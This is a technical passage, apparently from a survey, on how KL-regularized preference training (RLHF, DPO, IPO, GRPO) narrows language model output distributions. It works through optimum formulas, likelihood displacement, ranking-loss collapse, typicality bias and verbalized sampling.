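Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. The penalty rewards the policy both for high entropy, which means spreading its probability, and for choosing responses that are likely under the reference model. A single coefficient, β, weights both, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further from the reference also weakens the incentive to spread probability. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part of the penalty its own weight.

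But removing the penalty would narrow the distribution further. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a policy that maximizes reward alone always gives the highest-rewarded answer, even when only 51% of raters prefer it. The narrowing in the middle row of the table therefore comes from the reward, and a penalty with a small β is too weak to offset it. In the bottom row, the reference also contributes to the narrowing.

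### Values of β in practice

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. The preference odds of 4 become about a million at β = 0.1 and about 10⁶⁰ at β = 0.01.

β can be even lower in GRPO. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives 0.04 as the original default but uses 0.001 in its main experiments. The lower value gave slightly better results on three of four tasks, and at 0.04 the model temporarily produced long, often nonsensical responses. Developers thus have reasons to choose a small β that are unrelated to the spread of answers.

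The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. The odds rule assumes that rewards keep the scale of the Bradley–Terry fit, on which an 80/20 preference split corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If a developer multiplies the rewards by 5, then β = 0.5 acts like 0.1. Many versions of GRPO divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, this deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward gap and reduces the effective β to half or less. The reward gap to use in the odds rule is the one after all such rescaling.

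At the usual settings, then, a model that fully optimizes the RLHF objective almost always gives the majority's answer, even when asked to answer like a random member of the population.

### Small reward differences and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what policy would result if training solved the problem perfectly. They work with the log of the probability ratio, which holds for any reward, including those that do not come from raters:

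$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely. An error of 0.1 in a reward model could favor one of two equally good answers just as strongly.

With RLVR, all correct answers usually receive the same reward, so the last term is zero and β drops out. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the reference policy gives one of them 60% of the time, the other 4%, and wrong answers 36%. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero, and the correct solutions rise to 93.75% and 6.25%. Dymetman describes this limit as the reference policy conditioned on correctness. The ratio between the two correct solutions stays at 15 to 1 whatever the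 value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. They started from a uniform distribution and trained it for 3,000 steps against a chosen reward and reference. When one of two equally rewarded answers was 15 times as likely as the other under the reference, it was also 15 times as likely after training.

Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. A ratio of 15 to 1 fails that test, so they adjust the rewards to make the rarer good answers more likely. But if the aim is to remove errors and otherwise preserve the reference distribution, the same result is ideal. The formula does not predict that training on equal rewards will make the common solution more dominant among correct ones.

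When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, two answers become equally likely at exactly one value of β:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\ln\pi_{ref}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{ref}(y_2)}.$$

In another simulation, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, and a rarer answer had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a tie at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the preferred answer did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Under the formula, the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one at β = 0.15, but the rare one is 22 times as likely at β = 0.05. Tuning β to keep several good answers likely would therefore be difficult, especially since a training run uses one β for thousands of prompts with different rewards.

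### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, D_KL(π‖π_ref), is called the *reverse* KL, and D_KL(π_ref‖π) is called the *forward* KL. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, because only the forward KL becomes infinite when the policy assigns zero probability to an answer that the reference model can produce. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) applies this reasoning to RLVR and argues that the reverse KL confines a policy to the base model's most likely regions.

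GX-Chen and colleagues object that the intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible distribution can match both peaks with either divergence. What matters is how the penalty changes the optimum. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi^*_{fwd}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so correct answers again keep their reference ratio. Unequal rewards give different results, as the running example with an even reference shows.

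| β | Probability of A, reverse KL | Probability of A, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75.6% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9999% | 99.6% |

As β falls, the forward penalty narrows the distribution much more slowly than the reverse penalty does. At small β, answer B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty. This is an advantage, but the optimum still isn't 80/20 at any of these values. The forward penalty also doesn't prevent double counting. With a reference at 80/20 and β = 1, the optimum puts A at 91.2%. Xiao and colleagues consider a family of divergences that includes both kinds of KL, and find that replacing one with another does not remove the reference policy's bias.

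A developer can use forward KL as a penalty, or can instead minimize the forward KL from a desired distribution to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that these procedures differ, because following the gradient of the penalized objective does not generally minimize the forward KL from any fixed distribution to the policy. Minimizing forward or reverse KL between the policy and the desired distribution gives the same answer if the model can represent that distribution exactly, but can give different answers otherwise.

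Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so the third token can depend on the first only through the second. The model therefore cannot represent the reference policy conditioned on correctness.

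With the reverse KL and β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. Minimizing the forward KL to the conditioned reference kept the distribution much broader, but raised the share of correct sequences only from 35% to 39%. When a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, the choice of divergence determines how much accuracy it gives up for coverage. The example shows that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how strongly the mechanism affects large models, which can represent far more distributions.

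### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the form of this optimum by comparing it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and normalizes the result. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution, or posterior. Training is then an attempt to approximate this posterior with a neural network.

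Korbak and colleagues use this to distinguish choosing the wrong posterior from choosing the right one and failing to approximate it. Better optimization solves only the second problem. They also explain that reward alone is a poor objective for a language model because, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the optimal policy produces only the highest-rewarded responses.

The Bayesian interpretation also helps explain the double counting, because Bayes' rule assumes that the evidence isn't already included in the prior. If the reference policy has already learned the population's 80/20 split, the raters' 80/20 split is the same information again. Setting β to 0.1 is like observing that evidence ten times. The resulting near certainty is wrong if the model should reproduce the split, but reasonable if it should identify the answer most people prefer, since repeated 80/20 votes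 would settle that question.

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. It does preserve more of both than training on reward alone, but how much diversity survives depends on β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with a positive reference probability still has a positive probability at the optimum. In the running example at β = 0.1, answer B keeps a positive probability but would appear about once in a million samples.

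Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Training that does not reach the optimum

All these results describe optima, and real training probably often stops far from them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, states that for right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1/β. At β = 0.04, the increase is 25, so a model that solved a problem once in a million attempts would then solve it more than 99.99% of the time. Trained models still fail many problems that their reference policies sometimes solve, so they cannot be at this optimum.

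Stopping early can leave a model less narrow than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues accept that it reduces the bias, but note that further training still leads towards a biased optimum. A limit on the total KL divergence does little to prevent narrowing on a single question, because moving from an 80/20 split between answers A and B to always answering A adds only 0.22 nats. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

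Training can also leave a model's distribution narrower than the one that maximizes the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to choose either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and everything else earned 0. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended with the model giving a single answer, most often 1, which the base model already favoured.

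GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the equal-reward formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s stays the same as in the reference policy. Under that formula, a complete collapse would require a reference policy that almost always chose the same number, and every run should then have ended on that number. The runs ended on different numbers, so the path of training must have contributed.

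Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse gradient ascent on expected reward alone, with a separate adjustable score for each answer. If p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average, then the log ratio of answers i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

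In the example with two correct solutions at 60% and 4%, the average reward is 0.64, so both have an advantage of 0.36. The update is 0.216 for the common solution and 0.014 for the rare one. The common solution gains more, although the rewards are equal, because the model samples it more often. The advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so the gap widens more slowly and a finite run may keep both solutions, although Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable.

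A KL penalty opposes this drift, but only weakly when β is small. If the ratio between two correct answers has doubled since the start of training, the penalty favours the rarer one by β ln 2. At β = 0.001, that is 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. Dymetman found that a version of the three-token model still collapsed under exact gradient steps at small β, even though it could represent the ideal distribution exactly. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

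Training can also make the best response less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Even with exact gradients and a KL penalty, a standard policy-gradient method steadily raises the average reward while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. This is a worst case built for a proof, but it shows that a good starting distribution and a KL penalty do not guarantee that the best response stays likely during training.

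Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference to the latest policy at intervals, which allows a stronger penalty at each stage. But resets are a drawback for anyone trying to match a population, because each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds again by the preference odds to the power 1/β. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the optimum after i rounds is the same as that of a single round from the original reference with β divided by i. Starting from an even reference with β = 1, three rounds turn an 80/20 preference into a 98.5/1.5 split.

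### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty. Dymetman names two 2025 papers that recommend this for long chains of reasoning, including the one on DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system. Without the penalty, the odds rule no longer applies. When one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model always gives that answer. When several answers tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them scores equally well, so the result depends on the starting point, the sampling noise and the optimizer.

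*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to write database queries. Without a penalty, the model's entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and accuracy levelled off. A penalty that started at β = 0.005, fell to 0.001 at step 40 and ended at step 80 prevented the early collapse, and accuracy continued to improve. Since the penalty was zero from step 80, it must have changed the path of training rather than the final optimum, probably by slowing the early loss of alternatives.

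*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related failure in small models trained from scratch. When reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO without a KL term got worse as training continued. The KL term, when included, tied the policy to the version that had generated the latest samples, so it limited how fast the policy changed but did not keep it close to a fixed reference.

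A developer can check whether a run with a fixed reference reached its optimum by estimating the optimal policy without training it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each one by exp(r/β). Each answer's share of the total weight estimates its probability under the optimal policy. At very small β, nearly all the weight falls on a few responses, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

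If the trained model's shares match the estimate but not the population, the reward, β or the reference policy has to change, because better optimization would produce the same distribution. If the model is narrower than the estimate, it has lost answers during training, so the settings to examine are the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and the early value of β. If the model is broader, training has probably not converged, and continuing with the same objective is likely to narrow it.

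## What DPO does with a finite set of comparisons

The odds rule gives DPO's optimum when comparisons are unlimited and cover every response. Real preference data covers only a few responses to each prompt, often with a single label per pair. On such data, DPO can narrow a model more than the rule predicts and move probability to responses no rater has seen.

### A proper score for the wrong quantity

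For two answers A and B, let Δ be the amount by which training has changed their log-odds:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}.$$

In DPO, σ(βΔ) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B, and the loss is the log score of that prediction. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat DPO as ordinary logistic prediction in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, with two responses as the input and the rater's choice as the label. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPO Unchained* that this loss is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of raters who prefer A to B.

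The share of people who prefer answer A to answer B can differ from the share who would give answer A themselves. Suppose 40% of people would answer A, 35% B and 25% C, and everyone who would answer C prefers A to B. Then 65% of people prefer A to B, so the odds are 1.86 to 1, although A is only 1.14 times as common an answer as B. Comparisons are even less informative when the prompt asks for a random integer. A rater may have no preference between 42 and 17, or may prefer the one that looks more random, and neither judgement shows how often a model should give each number.

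The two shares are equal if a question has only two answers and each rater prefers the one they would give. Even then, DPO's loss scores the forecast σ(βΔ), but users see samples from π. A policy that almost never answers B can therefore still give a perfect forecast of 80%.

### Ten labels or one

Suppose ten raters compare A with B and eight choose A. Their total loss is

$$-8\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)-2\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

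The loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which gives Δ = ln 4/β, or 13.9 at β = 0.1. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy then gives A a probability of 99.9999%, the same as under the odds rule. A policy that matched the raters' 80/20 split would have an average loss of 0.654, much closer to the 0.693 before DPO training than to the minimum of 0.500.

If a single rater compares the pair and chooses A, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum for any value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can happen even when the true preference is 80/20, because a small sample may contain only votes for A. The chance of this is 80% with one rater, 51% with three and 33% with five. A single rater chooses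 B one time in five, and the loss then pushes A's probability towards zero.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove the divergence for data in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response separately. A larger β can slow the approach to the limit but cannot change it. Fisch et al. argue that real training is closer to these conditions than it may seem, since models have billions of parameters and each pair usually has only one or a few labels.

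Real models also generalize between prompts, but at β = 0.1 this does little to prevent narrowing. If 1,000 similar prompts have one label each, 800 for A and 200 for B, a model that memorizes them moves towards certainty in A on the 800 prompts and in B on the other 200. A model that cannot tell the prompts apart learns as if they were a single pair with 800 labels for A and 200 for B, and its optimum is again a shift of 13.9.

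RLHF has the same problem in principle, because fitting a reward model perfectly to unanimous labels would require infinite reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

DPO runs stop at a finite Δ because the gradient, whose size is βσ(−βΔ), shrinks as Δ grows. At βΔ = 5, it is about 1% of its starting value. With β = 0.1, this happens at Δ = 50, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 5 × 10²¹.

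The gradient also contains β as a factor, so a lower β does not always move the policy further. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. At β = 0.0005 the model hardly moved from its reference. Its KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and only 0.54 at β = 0.01. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, but Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW when β was very small. A model whose predictive distribution stays broad at a very small β may therefore have barely trained.

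### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

To keep the shift finite, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). For a pair in which the rater chose A, the loss is

$$\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

and if the rater chose B, −Δ takes the place of Δ. At β = 0.1 the target for a single label is a shift of 5. For the pair labelled 8 to 2, the average loss is 0.8(Δ − 5)² + 0.2(Δ + 5)², which is lowest at Δ = 3. The table compares the two methods on an isolated pair with an even reference and β = 0.1.

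| Labels for A and B | DPO: best Δ | DPO: probability of A | IPO: best Δ | IPO: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 4.1 | 98.3% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 8 to 2 | 13.9 | 99.9999% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 9 to 1 | 22.0 | above 99.9999% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 to 0 | no limit | approaches 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

IPO also amounts to a proper score on comparisons. If the forecast is ½ + βΔ instead of σ(βΔ), then β² times the IPO loss is the forecast's squared error, or Brier score. The shift stays finite because this forecast is linear in Δ and reaches 100% at Δ = 5, whereas the logistic forecast would need an infinite Δ.

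Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three answers. The data contained one comparison of each pair, and one answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave that answer a probability close to 1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large.

A finite optimum can still be too narrow, as the 95.3% in the table shows. IPO comes nearer to the raters' shares at β = 0.25. With an even reference, it gives 59.9% for a 60/40 preference, 76.9% for 80/20 and 85.8% for 95/5. DPO at β = 1 would match all three shares exactly, but only with enough labels to estimate each one. On a pair with one label, DPO would still diverge, whereas IPO at β = 0.25 would stop at 88%. If the reference already favours A, both methods count the same opinion twice.

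### Likelihood displacement

Both losses depend on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not on their sum. Suppose each response in a pair starts at 1%. Training lowers the preferred one to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.0001%. Δ is now 6.9, and DPO's loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41, although the preferred response is only a tenth as likely as before. Nearly 2% of the probability has moved to other responses.

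In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log probability of preferred responses. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they give the same answer in other words.

Fisch and colleagues show that, under the conditions of their proof, a policy can minimize DPO's loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Similarly, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if raters compare only two of three answers, any probability for the third is optimal under IPO as long as the other two have the right ratio. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) links DPO's over-optimization to such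 gaps in the data. It proposes training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring responses on which the policies agree.

A formula from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, shows how a training step can lower both responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small gradient step changes these log probabilities by

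$$c\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l)\quad\text{and}\quad c\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2),$$

where c is positive. The difference is c‖g_w − g_l‖², so the preferred response never loses ground relative to the rejected one. But if the gradients overlap so much that g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², the preferred response becomes less likely, and the rejected one falls even faster. This tends to happen when the model represents the two responses in similar ways.

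Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens before running DPO. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Intuitively, "Never" is a stronger negation than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model towards "Yes". When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Displacement also occurred with IPO, so a finite target for Δ does not prevent it.

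In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss.

Whether displacement narrows the distribution depends on where the probability goes. Jian and colleagues argue that it tends to go to the response that was already most likely. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect responses, none of which was its most likely response. Both the correct responses and the omitted one gained probability. This is not a general rule, since Razin and colleagues found that "Yes" rose from a low probability in a model that had just learned to answer "No".

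When training with DPO, it is useful to record the log probability of preferred responses separately from the margin. For a survey question with options A and B, it is also useful to record the share of replies that match neither option. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, so if A and B both become less likely, other replies must have become more likely.

### Perfect rankings from a collapsed model

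*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking accuracy can completely fail to reveal collapse. Its main experiments used a ranking loss on lists of four responses instead of standard DPO. This loss rewards the model for scoring the best response above the other three, then the second best above the remaining two, and so on. A response's score was its average log probability per token, with no reference policy. The data were 5,383 lists about driving, with the responses in each list ranked by the severity of the physical consequences.

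After three passes over the data, Llama-2-7B scored the best response highest in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. Yet 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated the meaningless token "textt". Of the probability removed from other tokens relative to the base model, 89% had gone to "textt".

The researchers repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training budget, twelve of them onto a single token. In the other two, most samples cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse at six times the budget. Two more models had not collapsed at three times the budget, the most the researchers tried on them.

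The collapse was caused by a shift in the model's last internal vector, which the output layer converts into token scores. Training added nearly the same vector at every position, in both good and bad responses. In four collapsed runs, this lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. A ranking loss depends only on differences, so it barely penalized the shift. Adding the vector to a base model that had not had this training made it collapse too, while random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the vector's effect on the token scores reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 test prompts.

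Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B with several losses on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. DPO at β = 0.1 did not collapse, even with three times the budget, and at most 3% of its samples were degenerate. A reward model scored its samples higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts. The per-token ranking loss still collapsed when the researchers added a reference policy, so the reference policy does not explain why DPO did better.

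Their explanation is that the losses stop widening the margin at different points. By the 1% criterion used above, DPO stops at a margin of about 50 nats for a whole response, or 0.3 nats per token for responses of average length. The per-token ranking loss, with β = 0.12, stops at about 42 nats *per token*. SimPO, a published method that also averages over tokens, stops at about 2.4 nats per token. SimPO did not collapse onto one token at its usual budget, but it did with full fine-tuning and three times the budget. It did not collapse this way at either budget when training started from a fine-tuned model instead of a base model.

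The study therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary DPO to make a model repeat a single token endlessly. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked unseen responses more accurately tended to produce samples that reward models scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Most of these runs started from base models and used losses that push harder than DPO, so the correlation may not hold for other training setups. Even so, ranking accuracy alone cannot show that a model still generates varied or even readable text.

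### Preferences that no reward can fit

More data removes the problem of single labels but not every error. DPO gives each response one score, β ln(π/π_ref), and predicts preferences from the differences between scores. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. To match these preferences, the scores in each pair must differ by ln 4, so A and C differ by ln 16 and the model predicts that 94% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 80%, no set of scores fits all three preferences. Wills and colleagues measure such inconsistencies among sets of three responses and prove that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error.

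*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the model's closest predictions to the real preferences, measured by KL divergence. When the model can't fit the preferences exactly, which predictions are closest depends on which pairs are sampled. The table shows the best fit when all three true preferences are 80/20.

| Pairs in the data | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C | Shift between A and C at β = 0.1 |
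|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 80% | 94.1% | 27.7 |
| All three equally often | 72.5% | 87.5% | 19.4 |
| Almost all A–C | 66.7% | 80% | 13.9 |

The same population can thus produce shifts that differ by a factor of two.

DPO can also be limited by which distributions the policy can represent. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but that the policy cannot represent every distribution. DPO then finds the achievable rewards closest to the true ones, weighting each pair in proportion to how often raters compared it.

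In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third, DPO raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second, which is the best. The average reward then falls below that of the starting policy, even with unlimited error-free data. Two-stage RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the analysis assumes a large β, so the example proves that the failure is possible but does not show how common it is in large models.

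*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how sampling affects IPO. IPO's optimum shifts the log-odds between two answers, relative to the reference model, by the difference between their average win rates against the sampled answers, divided by β. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, and a poor answer C loses every comparison with either. If the data samples all three equally often, A's average win rate exceeds B's by 0.2, which gives a shift of 2 at β = 0.1. If it samples only A and B equally often, the difference is 0.3 and the shift is 3. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, A's share of their combined probability is 88% in the first case and 95% in the second. Leaving poor answers out of the data therefore narrows the model's distribution over the good ones. DPO's optimum does not depend on the sampling in this way if preferences follow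 the Bradley–Terry model.

The effect can compound when developers collect new comparisons from the latest model and use that model as the next reference. A model that favours good answers samples them more often, and the next round widens the gap between them and other answers. Chen and colleagues prove that with aggressive updates, this loop can drive IPO towards a single answer when preferences have a clear order, or make it oscillate when they form a cycle. They find similar dynamics for DPO. They also identify settings under which the loop converges, so repeated training does not have to end in collapse.

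## Checking whether raters and rewards favour typical and confident answers

The odds rule turns a reward gap into a probability gap, whatever caused the reward gap. A reward can contain a bonus for familiar text or for stated confidence, or it can be highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. Such effects persist as the preference data grows, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, because more comparisons do not correct a preference that raters really have.

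### Typicality bias

Typicality bias is a preference for familiar, predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to find text more truthful when it is easy to read. As a measure of typicality they use the log probability of a response under the reference policy, which gives the reward

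$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{ref}(y),$$

where u is the real usefulness of the response and α the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{(u(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{ref}(y))/\beta}=\pi_{ref}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. With α equal to β, the exponent is 2, and a 60/40 split in the reference model becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69/31 after rescaling. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40. For one-token answers, an exponent of 2 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

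The double counting described earlier has the same form, with α = 1, because the raters' reward gap there equals the gap in ln π_ref. But those raters preferred A because they agreed with it. Raters with typicality bias would favour A even if they had no opinion on the question.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether average log probability per token under a base model predicted which response was rated more helpful. It did, with an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

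These values cannot be used directly in the exponent, which needs the α for the total log probability of a response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the difference in average log probability per token is a hundredth of the difference in total log probability, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057.

| α in the exponent | β | Exponent | A 60/40 reference becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0057 (100-token responses) | 0.1 | 1.06 | 61/39 |
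| 0.0057 (100-token responses) | 0.01 | 1.57 | 65/35 |
| 0.57 (one-token answers) | 0.1 | 6.7 | 94/6 |

The last row assumes that raters treat single tokens as they treat whole paragraphs, which the HelpSteer data cannot confirm. Responses with equal correctness ratings can also differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer response may be more predictable. The estimates are therefore good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that this preference is the main cause of narrowing.

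Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference data sets. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the data set and the base model. They did not match these pairs for correctness, so some of the excess over 50% may come from better answers being more probable. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the data sets, UltraFeedback, so that result concerns an AI judge, not human raters.

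The formula also predicts that, among equally useful answers, the one most probable under the reference policy will gain probability. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, they stay equally probable. Typicality bias alone therefore cannot explain why text-davinci-002 favoured 97 in the 2022 tests of random integers, because it would have made 42, the base model's most probable answer, even more probable.

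A developer can run the same test on other data:

1. Collect pairs of responses that are equally good and of similar length.
2. Compute each response's total log probability under the reference policy.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the difference in log probability. The slope estimates α. For a reward model, regress the difference in reward instead.
4. Divide α by the β used in training and add 1 to get the exponent.

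Subtracting α ln π_ref from the reward would cancel the bias. But if the estimate of α is too high, the corrected reward will favour improbable text, including nonsense.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several responses, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can request samples from the full distribution or only from its tails, for example responses with a probability below 10%.

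They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. When asked for one joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical reply is a distribution that can resemble the one learned in pretraining. Similarly, GPT-4o could write out a 70/30 distribution but not sample from it.

In creative writing tests on several models, verbalized sampling increased diversity, measured by embedding distance, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

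| Task | One response per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

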